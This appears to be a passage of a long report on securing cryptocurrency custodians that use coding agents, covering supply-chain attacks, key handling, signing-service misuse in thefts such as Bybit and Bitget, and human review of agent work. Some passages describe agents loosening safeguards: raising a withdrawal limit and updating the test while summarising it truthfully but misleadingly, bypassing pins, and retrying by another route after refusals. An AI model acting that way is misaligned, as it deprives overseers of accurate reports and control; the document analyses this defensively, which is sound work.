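Pinning a package takes little effort, but many firms still don't do it, according to the LiteLLM figures. A pinned package eventually needs an update, and somebody then has to decide whether to trust the new version. The tj-actions case also shows that pinning to a version label is much less safe than pinning to a checksum.

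Waiting works because people tend to find malicious packages quickly. In the Ledger, Nx, npm and LiteLLM cases, they found them within hours. PyPI gives three days as an example of how long to wait. If everyone waited, security researchers could still find malware, because they scan new packages without waiting for customers to install them. But discovery could be harder, because errors on users' machines helped expose both the September npm attack and the March LiteLLM attack.

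Waiting a short time before installing a new software release may not protect against a patient attacker. In 2024, someone who had spent about two years becoming a trusted contributor to XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, put a backdoor into it. The backdoor went undetected for about five weeks, until the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that logins were taking half a second longer than they should.

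Waiting to install updates also delays security fixes. PyPI recommends combining the wait with a scan for known vulnerabilities, and some update tools exempt security fixes by default. Those exemptions matter more as AI shortens the time attackers need to exploit a flaw. The programs Google found on the exposed server were set up to work out a weakness by comparing the software before and after its fix, so every published fix could help an attacker find firms that had not yet installed it.

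LiteLLM's history shows that a firm that checks provenance still depends on how well the supplier controls its build pipeline. After March, the project responded to a stolen token by replacing long-lived publishing tokens with PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which uses short-lived credentials and lets users check whether a release came through the usual build process. In October the attacker took over the build process itself, and the malicious release came through the expected channel.

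Removing secrets from the agent's machine helps in more of these cases than provenance does, and it doesn't depend on recognizing the malware. Stripe's practice of keeping its agents away from live systems and the internet follows this reasoning. However, these measures protect only what is on the machine. If a poisoned package passes the tests and the firm includes it in its own software, the pipeline will deploy it. In the signing service, it would run next to everything needed to make a transfer. Pinning and review therefore matter most for the few programs that can move money.

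A coding agent can weaken some of these defenses by accident. While trying to repair a failed build, it may find that a newer package fixes the problem, then change the pin or skip the waiting period to install it. A firm can require a person to approve changes to pinned versions and to the agent's settings. It can also enforce the waiting period on an internal package server, as long as the agent's machine cannot directly reach the public collections.

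## Holding a key and being able to make it sign

Even if a custodian protects its private keys perfectly, an intruder who can submit requests to its signing service can get transactions signed without seeing a key. The attackers in several of the largest recent thefts, apparently including the one from Binance, never had a key.

A firm can truthfully say that its coding agents have no access to keys even if one of those agents can change and deploy the program that determines what the keys sign.

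### A key from creation to destruction

Elaine Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the main guideline on the subject from the US standards agency NIST, defines key management as the handling of keys over their whole life. The CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS), maintained by an industry body called the CryptoCurrency Certification Consortium, applies the same idea to cryptocurrency and grades systems on three levels. A coding agent's work can touch a key at every stage of the key's life, even if nobody intends the agent to handle keys.

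| Stage | What should happen | How an agent's work could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | A device makes the key from unpredictable numbers | A script uses a predictable source of numbers |
| Storage | The key stays in protected hardware or in encrypted form | The agent copies it into a configuration file, or reads one that already contains it |
| Use | The key signs approved transfers only | New code writes secrets to a log or passes on unchecked requests |
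| Backup | A protected copy survives the loss of a device | A backup script puts the copy somewhere with weaker protection |
| Rotation | A new key replaces the old one | A script sends coins to a wrong address or leaves some behind |
| Destruction | Every copy disappears | A cleanup misses a copy or deletes a key that still controls coins |

Mistakes in generating keys are particularly hard to notice, because a weak key signs just as well as a strong one. TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* describes such a mistake in Coldcard, a device that stores bitcoin keys offline. A software bug from March 2021 reduced the strength of some keys from 128 bits to as little as 40. A computer that tried a million keys a second would get through all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possibilities at 40 bits in 13 days, but would need far longer than the age of the universe at 128 bits. Starting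 on July 30, 2026, thieves took about 1,816 bitcoin, worth $116 million, from more than 5,200 addresses without touching any of the devices.

The bug is older than today's coding agents, but an agent could write a similar one that would pass the usual tests. The simplest precaution is to have certified hardware generate the keys, without any agent-written script.

Coding agents add a risk of their own, because an agent can expose a private key just by opening a file that contains it. The file's contents go to the computers that run the agent's model, usually at another company, and may remain in a saved transcript. This can happen when an agent opens an old configuration file only to find the name of a server. A careful firm would then treat the key as exposed and replace it.

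NIST generally discourages backing up a private signature key, because a second copy casts doubt on who made a signature and an owner who loses the key can usually create a new one. But losing a blockchain key also means losing the coins, so the CCSS requires a backup. Each backup is another copy that a script could expose.

Replacing a key is harder too. NIST suggests using a private signature key for no more than one to three years. An ordinary blockchain address is derived from its key, so changing the key means sending all the coins to a new address, and a mistake in that transfer can't be reversed. Customers may also keep paying into the old address for years, which is a reason not to destroy the old key. An agent that deletes keys that look unused could therefore cause a permanent loss even if nothing is stolen.

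### What HSMs, MPC wallets and multisig protect

A hardware security module (HSM) generates a key internally and never releases it. A program sends the HSM a transfer and receives a signature. An attacker who breaks into that program cannot copy the key, and can no longer sign once the firm cuts off the program's access. Until then, the HSM will sign any transfer the attacker sends through the program, unless it has rules limiting what it signs.

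A multiparty computation (MPC) wallet has no complete key to steal. The mathematics is easiest to see with Schnorr signatures, a type that Bitcoin has supported since 2021. The signer picks a fresh random number k and calculates

s = k + e·x

where x is the private key and e is a number calculated from the transfer and some public values. (All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime number.) Suppose that one machine holds x₁ and k₁ and another holds x₂ and k₂, where x₁ + x₂ = x and k₁ + k₂ = k. The first machine calculates s₁ = k₁ + e·x₁ and the second calculates s₂ = k₂ + e·x₂. The sum of the two results is k + e·x, the same signature that the whole key would have produced, though neither machine ever had the whole key.

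Real systems add steps to detect a machine that doesn't follow the protocol, and they split the key differently if any two of three machines should be able to sign. They can also replace the shares from time to time without changing the key, so that a share stolen before a replacement can't be combined with one stolen after it. None of this affects e, so the machines will still calculate a correct signature for a theft, just as they would for a customer's withdrawal.

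A multisig wallet uses several complete keys. On Bitcoin, the network checks that enough of them have signed, while on Ethereum a program on the blockchain does this. Anyone can see on the ledger how many signatures are required, and one stolen key is not enough to move the coins. With multi-party computation (MPC), the ledger shows a single ordinary signature, and the requirement that several machines sign together exists only in the firm's systems.

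MPC and multisig both depend on the machines being hard to take over together. Machines in different countries may still receive their software from one deployment pipeline, and a single harmful update could then reach all of them, whether an intruder planted it or an agent wrote it by mistake. A firm with three signing machines should check who can change the software on any two of them.

### Three signers that trust one system

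This example shows how much protection remains if the signing machines sign whatever the request system sends them. Suppose a custodian has three signing machines, each with its own key in its own HSM, and any two can move the coins. The request system is a separate program that collects approved withdrawals and sends them to all three machines. Each machine checks only that the message came from the request system, then signs.

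1. An intruder takes over the request system, or an agent with access to it goes wrong.
2. The request system sends an order to pay 500 ether to an address that no customer named.
3. The first machine confirms that the order came from the request system and signs.
4. The second machine makes the same check, gets the same answer and signs.
5. The blockchain network finds two valid signatures and records the transfer.

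All three keys are still secret. The second signature added nothing, because both machines relied on the same evidence.

Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of breaking into each signing machine, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of taking over the request system. The chance of breaking into at least two of the three machines is about 0.03%, but the chance that the coins are at risk is about 1.03%, nearly all of it from the request system. If the custodian bought two more machines and required three signatures out of five, the total would fall only to about 1.00%. Halving the chance of a request system takeover would help far more, and so would giving the signers a basis for rejecting its requests.

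The percentages are invented. Breaking into a well-run HSM is probably much harder than taking over a request system that engineers update every week, which would make the imbalance greater.

### Stolen keys and misused signing systems

The January 2018 theft from the Japanese exchange Coincheck is the classic case of key theft. The exchange kept all its customers' NEM, another cryptocurrency, in a hot wallet with a single key. In March, Coincheck concluded that attackers had emailed malware to employees, reached the server that handled NEM, and taken the private key from it. They sent themselves 523 million coins, worth about $530 million at the time. An HSM or a multisig wallet would have addressed the weakness in this case.

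Nobody is known to have stolen a key in the 2024 theft from DMM Bitcoin. SlowMist reported the loss of 4,502.9 bitcoin that summer, while the cause was still under investigation. The FBI and Japanese police later concluded that the attackers had "likely" altered a genuine payment request, so the case probably involved misuse of a key rather than theft of one.

Bitget, another large exchange, reported the clearest case of misuse. On September 24, 2026, its systems detected unauthorized transfers from hot wallets. It later said the transfers also affected some "warm" wallets, a loose industry term for wallets between hot and cold. According to The Hacker News' *Bitget Says Suspected North Korean Hackers Stole $351.6M After Backend Compromise* (2026), chief executive Gracy Chen said the attacker had taken over an important system behind the wallets, used it to falsify transaction data, and "triggered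 our authorization process to move funds out".

*Bitget Restarts Bitcoin Withdrawals Following $387.5m Wallet Breach* (Mascellino, 2026) reports the company's fuller explanation of the September 28 breach. Through a flaw in an outside supplier's security product, the attacker obtained powerful internal credentials and used them to send withdrawal commands that bypassed Bitget's risk controls. Bitget raised its loss estimate from $351.6 million to about $387.5 million after finding more transfers from the breach, in Zcash and TRON. It valued its protection fund at over $464 million, enough to cover the loss.

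Together, the two statements suggest that the attacker could bypass the risk checks and that the signing step accepted commands from anyone with the right credentials. Bitget has not published enough detail to confirm this.

Bitget also said that its investigation so far had ruled out a private-key compromise, and Grigera Naón (2026), in *North Korea accused of plundering Bitget for $387 million*, reports the same from Chen's livestream. An exchange has an interest in saying so, because stolen keys would worry customers more. The claim is plausible, since the thieves took coins from many blockchains at once, as one would expect if they controlled a system that served all the wallets. But a theft from a shared store of keys could look the same. NIST defines compromise more broadly than Bitget does and includes unauthorized use, so by NIST's definition the attacker did compromise Bitget's keys,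 even if nobody copied them.

Deloitte Tohmatsu's *Cybersecurity Issues and Countermeasures in Crypto-Asset-Related Businesses* (2026), a research paper for Japan's financial regulator, describes many other thefts in enough detail to sort them the same way. Some of its cases appear here with the three above.

| Case | Loss | What the attackers gained | Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincheck, January 2018 | $530 million | The private key | Key theft |
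| Poly Network, July 2023 | $10 million | A signing key, through malware where the firm built its programs | Key theft |
| DMM Bitcoin, May 2024 | $305 million | Probably the ability to alter a payment request | Misuse |
| CoinStats, June 2024 | $2 million | Signing keys, through the firm's cloud systems | Key theft |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | Control of what the wallet supplier's website sent for signing | Misuse |
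| BigONE, July 2025 | $27 million | Control of software that operated the hot wallets | Misuse |
| SwissBorg, September 2025 | $42 million | Control of a supplier's program that prepared transactions | Misuse |
| Resolv, March 2026 | $25 million | The right to change who could use a key | Misuse, by changing the rules |
| Bitget, September 2026 | $387.5 million | Credentials for sending withdrawal commands | Misuse |

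Outsiders often cannot tell whether a key was stolen or misused, because the signatures are identical. After thieves took $12 million from Chainflip, a service for swapping coins between blockchains, Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Assume it's cooked* noted that the transfer had a valid signature from the service's own key. That pointed to a stolen key, but Chainflip replaces its key regularly, and it was unclear how anyone could have obtained the current one. If an intruder had instead made Chainflip's own systems sign the transfer, the ledger would look the same.

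Published statistics do little to separate stolen keys from misused systems. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* attributes about 76% of losses in the first half of 2026, but only about 15% of incidents, to attacks on infrastructure and operations, a category that includes both. TRM Labs says the category was mostly theft of private keys and seed phrases, the lists of words from which a wallet can recreate its keys.

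Its own figures make that doubtful. The thefts from Drift and KelpDAO account for about $577 million of the roughly $739 million in the category, and Deloitte Tohmatsu's summaries mention no stolen key in either. The Drift attackers obtained a transaction that someone had signed in advance and used it to gain administrative control. The KelpDAO attackers abused how a bridge, a system that moves tokens between blockchains, verified its messages.

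The year before was similar. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* counts $2.87 billion stolen in 2025. Infrastructure attacks made up $2.2 billion of that, according to TRM's breakdown as reproduced by Deloitte Tohmatsu. Bybit alone lost two-thirds of that $2.2 billion through misuse. Misuse therefore accounted for much more of the stolen value than key theft in both periods, though this result depends on a very few cases. Key theft could still be more common by number of incidents, especially at small firms.

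The way attackers get in is a poor guide to which kind of theft follows. Elliptic observed in October 2025 that most of that year's North Korean thefts had begun with deceiving people. The CoinStats thieves tricked an employee into downloading malware and got keys. The thieves who sent a fake coding test to an employee of DMM's supplier apparently gained a way to alter a request instead.

The difference matters more once the theft has begun. A thief with a copied key can sign from anywhere at any time, so the firm has to move the remaining coins to new addresses before the thief takes them. A thief who can only misuse the signing service has to stay connected to it, so the firm can end the theft by shutting the service down, unless an earlier signature gave the thief a lasting permission.

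### Rules inside the signing boundary

The usual proposed defense against misuse is for the signer to check each request against its own rules. The signing boundary consists of the key and everything that must approve a request before the key signs. An HSM, each machine in an MPC wallet, or a wallet program on a blockchain can enforce these rules. The signer has to determine what a transaction would do from the transaction itself, because an intruder can falsify a description that comes from the request system.

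Destination rules work best for transfers within the firm. A cold wallet that only refills three hot wallets needs just three permitted addresses. An intruder, or an agent acting on planted text, could then move coins from that wallet to the firm's hot wallets but not to an outsider.

The same rule cannot protect the hot wallets, because an exchange has to pay any address that a customer names. The signer there needs to check something the request system cannot forge, such as a signature from the customer's phone on the amount and destination, before using the exchange's key. Under the CCSS, firms should similarly verify destinations and amounts through an approved channel before using a key. At Bitget, such a check might have stopped the false withdrawals, as long as the attacker could not also register a new phone for a customer. The exchange would have to protect phone registration about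 as well as it protects the keys, which would inconvenience customers who lose a phone.

A rule on amounts limits the damage from any request that gets past the other checks. The signer needs its own record of what it has already signed, since an intruder could otherwise split a large theft into many small payments.

Some of the worst losses came from transactions that were not payments. At Bybit, the transaction replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet. SwissBorg, a crypto investment platform, had deposited coins through a supplier called Kiln to earn rewards. On August 31, 2025, its staff signed what should have been a routine request to release some of them. Attackers had altered the transaction so that it also gave them the right to withdraw the deposits, and they used that right eight days later. A signer limited to payments and routine releases would have rejected both transactions.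 Deloitte Tohmatsu recommends separating the authority to make transfers from the authority to upgrade a wallet.

Standing authorizations, which appear to account for most of Binance's loss, also need a rule. A signer could reject any that lacks a known address, a fixed amount or a short time limit. Without that rule, one signature for a payment of zero could expose an entire balance.

Rules in the signing service don't help if a thief can copy the key and sign somewhere else. Only rules on the blockchain would still apply. A firm with good rules still needs an HSM, MPC or multisig. The example with three machines becomes much safer if each machine checks the rules separately.

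### Who can change the rules

The theft from Resolv, which issued a digital token called USR, shows the main weakness of this remedy. Attackers took over an outside collaborator's login to the code repository, found more credentials there, and got into Resolv's cloud systems. According to Deloitte Tohmatsu, they then gave themselves the right to sign by changing the key management service's policy, which determines who may use a key. They created a large quantity of USR without authorization. The key never had to leave the service, and the service applied its policy correctly. LiteLLM's attacker similarly used the owner's token to switch off a restriction.

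A signing policy protects against developers and their agents only if they cannot change it alone. Many firms now store these policies in the same repository as the rest of their code, which makes changes easy to review. But a coding agent can then propose a policy change as easily as a change to a web page, and whoever controls the pipeline may be able to put it into force. It is safer to let an agent draft a new policy but have the signing boundary accept it only with signatures from people outside the development team, made with keys that are not stored on any development machine.

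Those people have to understand what they are signing, which is realistic if the rules are short and rarely change. If a firm adds an exception every week for a new coin or business partner, its approvers will soon sign without reading.

Coding agents can test a proposed rule against last year's transfers or search for requests that it would wrongly allow. Neither task requires any power over the rule.

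A rule that is too strict may block every withdrawal on a Sunday night, and engineers will then want a quick way to bypass it. If one exists, an intruder with an engineer's access will look for it too, and an agent told to get withdrawals working again might use it in good faith.

Leaving out any way to change the rules is no better. The owners of the 514,000 ether locked up in 2017 could not replace the destroyed code that their wallets relied on.

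A workable compromise is to let a single employee on duty make a rule stricter or stop signing altogether, because the worst result is a delay, but to require the full set of approvers to loosen a rule, even in an emergency. The firm has to make sure it can reach enough of them on a Sunday night and accept that customers will sometimes wait several hours for money that is safe.

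## Knowing what one is approving

When a custodian asks several people to approve loosening a signing rule or releasing coins from a cold wallet, it relies on them to understand what they are approving. An approval is informed if the approver can see and understand what the action will do, through a channel that the requester does not control. An approver who sees only the requester's description has to trust the requester, and independent data helps little if the approver cannot read it.

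Blind signing means approving a transaction without being able to see independently what it will do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that some people do it because their software can't show the details and others because it is convenient. The alternative, clear signing, shows people the full details before they approve. People can also approve from habit, after accepting so many similar requests that they no longer read the information in front of them. Blind signing encourages this habit because few people keep reading a screen they can never understand.

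### The Bybit theft of February 2025

Bybit kept a large part of its ether in a cold wallet that required three signatures. Its executives prepared and approved transfers on a website run by Safe, which supplies free multisig software, and signed them with hardware devices.

On February 4, 2025, attackers broke into the computer of a Safe developer who had downloaded a software project, probably after someone tricked them into it. Safe and the Google security company Mandiant found that the attackers took over the developer's active sessions on Safe's cloud servers, which let them bypass the second login check. They worked during the developer's usual hours to avoid notice. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), this developer was one of very few people at Safe with that much access.

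From February 19 to 21, Safe's website delivered altered code. The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reports that Sygnia, a security company Bybit hired, found that the code acted only on transactions from Bybit's wallet and one other address, which probably belonged to the attackers. The site worked normally for everyone else, so no other customer had reason to report a problem.

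On February 21, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last of three executives to sign a routine transfer from the company's cold wallet. The signing page was at Safe's web address and showed the correct destination, but it had sent different data to the signing device. According to the blockchain security company CertiK, Zhou later said he had not checked the data on the device before approving.

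All three signatures were valid. The transaction the signers approved replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one the attackers had written. The attackers took about 401,000 ether and smaller amounts of related tokens, worth $1.46 billion in total. Two minutes after the transaction went through, they put clean code back on Safe's site. Half an hour after Zhou signed, his chief financial officer called and told him that all the ether was gone, according to the Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report.

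Checking their devices might not have enabled the signers to prevent the theft. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, compared how the intended and the false transaction would appear on common wallets. The displays differed slightly, but people can't read most of the data shown. The false transaction also resembled an ordinary transfer of tokens, and Bybit had approved a genuine transaction of similar form on January 14. The attackers did not control the devices, but only an expert who was looking for trouble would have understood what the devices showed.

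### The dispute over blame

Bybit (2025) announced that two forensic companies, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no compromise of its own infrastructure. In a reply published by the Safe Ecosystem Foundation (2025), the Safe team accepted that attackers had used a Safe developer's machine but said outside researchers had found no vulnerabilities in Safe's source code or its programs on the blockchain.

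Both statements seem to be true, but both are incomplete. Safe's source code may have been sound, but the attackers had changed the copy that Safe's servers deliver to customers. Bybit's computers were clean, but Bybit had chosen the supplier and the signing procedure.

Changpeng Zhao, the former chief executive of Binance, said that Safe's statement used "vague language to brush over the issues". He wanted to know how one developer's machine could affect Bybit's account, and how the attackers had got past the check on several signers' hardware devices. Safe and Mandiant largely answered his first question a week later, when they described the developer's access. Bybit was better placed to answer the second, and Zhou's admission and the unreadable data explain most of how the attackers got past the check.

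Other critics thought Bybit should not have used Safe at all. Charles Guillemet, an executive at Ledger, told the New York Times that Safe's tool suited hobbyists better than exchanges with billions in deposits. Ledger sells a competing system to companies and made the hardware device on which Zhou signed, so it had reasons to direct attention to Safe. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites a more damaging report from the same newspaper that Bybit knew the software was incompatible with another of its security services and kept using it. Zhou later conceded that Bybit should have moved to a better system, according to heise online's *Biggest theft in history*.

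Rivas and colleagues also criticize the choice, on technical grounds. Bybit needed little more than simple transfers, and a wallet limited to those could have shown its signers readable messages. Safe answered such criticism by saying that checking what one signs is an "industry-wide issue". Two other companies had lost money to the same kind of deception in the previous eight months, which supports Safe's claim but also means that Bybit had been warned.

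Safe was responsible for a setup in which one person's computer could change what customers saw, and Bybit was responsible for its procedure for protecting more than a billion dollars, which gave no signer a readable, independent view of the transaction.

### WazirX and Radiant Capital

On the day of the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) grouped it with the 2024 thefts from the Indian exchange WazirX and the lending service Radiant Capital. In all three, the attackers changed what signers saw when they approved transactions. The security company also assumed that attackers had taken over the computers of Bybit's signers, but Sygnia's investigation later contradicted this.

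WazirX's wallet required four of six signatures. The exchange's staff held five keys, and Liminal, the company that supplied the interface, held the sixth. On July 18, 2024, thieves obtained signatures from three employees and Liminal for a transaction that gave them control of the wallet. They then took about $235 million.

Liminal's *Update on WazirX Incident* blames three compromised computers at WazirX. Liminal's platform twice rejected a transfer because the data an employee had signed did not match the data the platform had prepared. The employees saw only that the transaction had failed, so they tried again. An error message explaining the mismatch might have stopped the theft. Liminal's own key signed last, because three employees already had. This fourth signature was based on no better information than theirs, since Liminal says its policy checks read fields that the attackers had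 filled with legitimate details.

WazirX blames Liminal. Inc42's *Forensic Probe Reveals WazirX’s Systems & Laptops Not Compromised* reports the exchange's announcement that Mandiant had found no evidence of compromise on the three laptops used for signing. This finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the attackers at both Safe and Radiant removed their malware afterwards. But Liminal's account is no more independent, since it rests on Liminal's own logs. The US and South Korean governments blamed North Korea in a joint statement with Japan, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan in January 2025, but this doesn't settle whose systems the attackers used. The same month, in *Sudhir Verma & Anr. versus Union of India* (2025), the Delhi High Court took up a petition from users who wanted a special team to investigate.

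Radiant's signers had been more careful than Bybit's. SecurityWeek's *$50 Million Radiant Capital Heist Blamed on North Korean Hackers* reports that in September 2024 a Radiant developer received a file from someone posing as a former contractor and shared it with colleagues for comment, infecting several computers. On October 16 three developers signed what looked like a routine adjustment, and the service lost about $50 million. Before signing, they had run the transaction through a simulator, which predicts its effects, and verified the data. In a statement quoted in The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*, Radiant said these checks "showed no obvious discrepancies".

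| Case | Source of the false display | What the signers relied on | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| WazirX, July 2024 | Employees' computers, according to Liminal; Liminal's systems, according to WazirX | Liminal's interface | Whose systems the attackers had entered |
| Radiant, October 2024 | Developers' computers | Safe's website, a simulator and data checks | None of importance |
| Bybit, February 2025 | Safe's website | Safe's website | Whether Safe or Bybit should have prevented it |

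Radiant's loss shows that more checks do not help much if they all run on a computer the attackers control.

### What a reviewer of an agent's code sees

When a coding agent finishes a task, it typically gives the reviewer a code change, a written summary and the results of tests, some of which the agent may have written. A reviewer who reads only the summary and test results depends on the agent much as Bybit's signers depended on Safe's page.

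Suppose an exchange asks an agent to find out why some large withdrawals fail. The agent finds that a limit blocks them, raises the limit and updates the test that expected the old one. In its summary, the agent reports that large withdrawals now work and all tests pass. Both statements are true, but a reviewer in a hurry could approve the change without learning that the exchange has lost a safeguard.

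Unlike Bybit's signers, code reviewers can see exactly what changed, because the repository shows them the new lines and an agent normally can't falsify that view. Code is also written for people to read, so reviewers can give informed approval if they have the time and skill to work out what the new lines will do. Tests help more if the agent didn't write them and can't edit them.

An agent's description of its change seems to influence reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarizes research in which coding agents differed systematically in how they described their pull requests, and these differences correlated with how much reviewers engaged and whether they merged the change. The descriptions may not be the cause, since an agent that writes clearer descriptions may also write better code.

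*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most permission prompts in commercial products show one raw line of command text. A developer can read the line and still may not know what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script.

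### How much people review, and what they miss

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened in popular repositories. About 61% had no recorded review. Agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034, so people left a recorded review on only 16% of the total. Some maintainers probably read changes without leaving a comment, so the true share is probably higher. Open-source projects also differ from custodians, and at least one company, Stripe, has a person review every pull request from its agents.

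Reviewers seem to take more trouble over AI-generated code when they do comment on it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on code written by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* gives the study's sample as 278,790 review conversations. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers are more careful or that the code needs more correction. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found that code size and complexity increased more when developers adopted suggestions from AI reviewers than when they adopted suggestions from people, which leaves more for the next reviewer to read.

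The quality of the code depends on which agent wrote it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed agents' pull requests, apparently the same 33,596, for 90 days after merging and compared them with 4,027 by people in the same repositories. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five agents differed more from one another than they did from people. A reviewer who has learned one agent's typical mistakes may therefore be poorly prepared for another's.

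None of these results measures how many dangerous changes reviewers let through, but there is a more direct measurement for permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users of Claude Code. In this mode a classifier, an automated check, blocks commands that look dangerous and lets the rest run without asking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users had been approving 97% of permission prompts. Resilient Cyber cited an earlier figure of 93% that spring.

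A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and people should approve them. Anthropic therefore tested people on dangerous commands. According to the software site Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The share people caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue can't explain why even people who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. Probably the prompts told them too little, or they did not expect danger. A firm that only reduced the number of prompts would still have a weak check.

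Anthropic benefits from this result because an agent that stops less often is more useful. It reports that auto mode users on its business plans produced about 25% more pull requests. People testing software may also care less about a bad command than people protecting their own systems. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these factors to explain easily.

Users also rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through individual prompts by reflex. But people may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous step. Still, a plan describes what the agent intends to achieve, which a single command rarely does.

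Other studies give similar reasons for careless approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, weak user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A tool that learns from past approvals what to allow automatically could therefore permanently allow actions that a user approved only because they were tired.

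### Checking a transaction by another route

After the Bybit theft, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) recommended checking each transaction on a separate, secure computer. The check compares hashes, which are checksums of the transaction data. A careful version would work like this:

1. The signer takes the destination and amount from the firm's own payment order, not from the signing page.
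2. A program on a separate computer calculates the hash that this transfer should have.
3. The hardware device displays the hash of the data it is about to sign.
4. The signer compares the two and refuses to sign if they differ.

At Bybit the hashes would have differed, and the signers could have noticed without understanding the data. Comparing hashes could also have exposed the false transactions at Radiant and WazirX, as long as the attackers did not control the separate computer. But people have to compare long strings of characters every time, and the strings usually match. After a few hundred matches, some people will check only the first and last few characters. The firm can have a second device compare the hashes, but then it has to protect that device too.

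Simulation can show a signer what a transaction will do, but only if the simulator receives the same data as the signing device. Radiant's simulator probably received harmless data from an infected computer and correctly predicted a harmless result. The simulator also has to report changes in who controls the wallet, as well as changes in balances. The transaction that Bybit's executives signed moved no coins by itself, so a simulator that listed only balance changes would have shown nothing alarming.

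A trusted display, such as a hardware device's screen, stays reliable even if the signer's computer is compromised. But the usual standard for readable messages on Ethereum fails when one instruction contains another, as happened at Bybit (Rivas et al.). A simpler wallet would help more than a better screen, because a signer can understand "send 500 ether to the hot wallet" on almost any display.

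Rules enforced by the signer work even if everyone approves blindly. Blockworks' *Profiting from disaster* sorts the products that companies advertised after the Bybit theft and judges that strict signing policies would have helped, while decentralized cloud storage did not address the problem. It also quotes the security researcher Taylor Monahan, who warned that elaborate wallet products can give attackers more to attack. A firm that buys another product to monitor its signing page should therefore ask who can change that product.

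The same principles apply to approving an agent's actions. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that an approval request first show a warning from the program that runs the agent, and then the agent's own words, because a model can attach a calm explanation to a dangerous command. It also proposes that a notification on a locked phone let the user refuse a request but not approve it.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) goes further and ties each approval to a specific effect, shown on a display the agent can't alter. If the action changes after approval, the approval no longer counts. With simulated approvers, this design completed all 97 ordinary test tasks and asked for approval less than once per task on average. It did not solve approver fatigue. When an attacker sent many requests in a row, roughly half of the attacks succeeded even with limits on the number of prompts. The simulated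 approvers had assumed habits, so the rates may not hold for people.

### Reading at the speed of agents

Many engineers would object that none of this is realistic because agents produce more than people can read, and they are right about reviewing everything in full. If careful review of a pull request takes half an hour, reviewing a thousand a week takes 500 hours, the full working time of 12 or 13 engineers. Stripe can afford that, but a small custodian can't, and the number of pull requests keeps growing. Asking people to approve every command as well would slow the work and, by Anthropic's figures, catch few of the dangerous ones.

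But a custodian needs informed approval only for actions it can't reverse and for changes to the programs that control them. An agent can try out a new layout for the company website without asking anyone, and automated checks can catch most of the errors. Hot wallet refills and signing rule changes are much rarer, and an organization can usually wait an hour for them. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* divides his work similarly, though for a different reason. He lets the agent run freely on his own code but returns to manual approval when its work affects other teams.

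The division is only as good as the method for deciding what needs approval. As *Approve What, Exactly?* notes, "fewer prompts help only if the prompts that remain are the ones that matter". An agent's own label for a change is a poor guide, since the agent may be wrong or under an outsider's influence. A change that looks harmless may not be, because a small correction to a shared library may end up in the signing service. A firm can instead base the decision on a list of what the finished program will be able to reach, and keep that list where the agent can't edit it.

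A refusal also has to remain effective when the agent tries another way. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* denied several requests, and the agent then tried a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit. If the agent can reach the same result through a command that needs no approval, the person has only delayed it, so the account's permissions have to block the result itself.

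The study also suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. At a custodian, that would help people decide where to focus. A prompt might state that a change affects only a test copy, or that it would allow the signing service to pay a new address with no way to recover the money.

Fewer approvals would not be enough unless approvers could also see more clearly what they were approving. Bybit's signers were three executives who were approving a single transfer and had time to check it, and they were not struggling to keep up with an agent.

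## Separation of duties when agents fill several roles

Adding approvers protects a transfer only if the approvers don't all fail together, as the three deceived signers at Bybit did. With coding agents, a firm can add approvers at almost no cost. One copy of a model writes a change, a second reviews it and a third deploys it, and the record lists three parties. In open-source projects, agents are already the only recorded reviewers of many agent-written changes. Whether such copies count as separate parties depends on what the firm wants the separation to prevent.

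### Where the rule comes from

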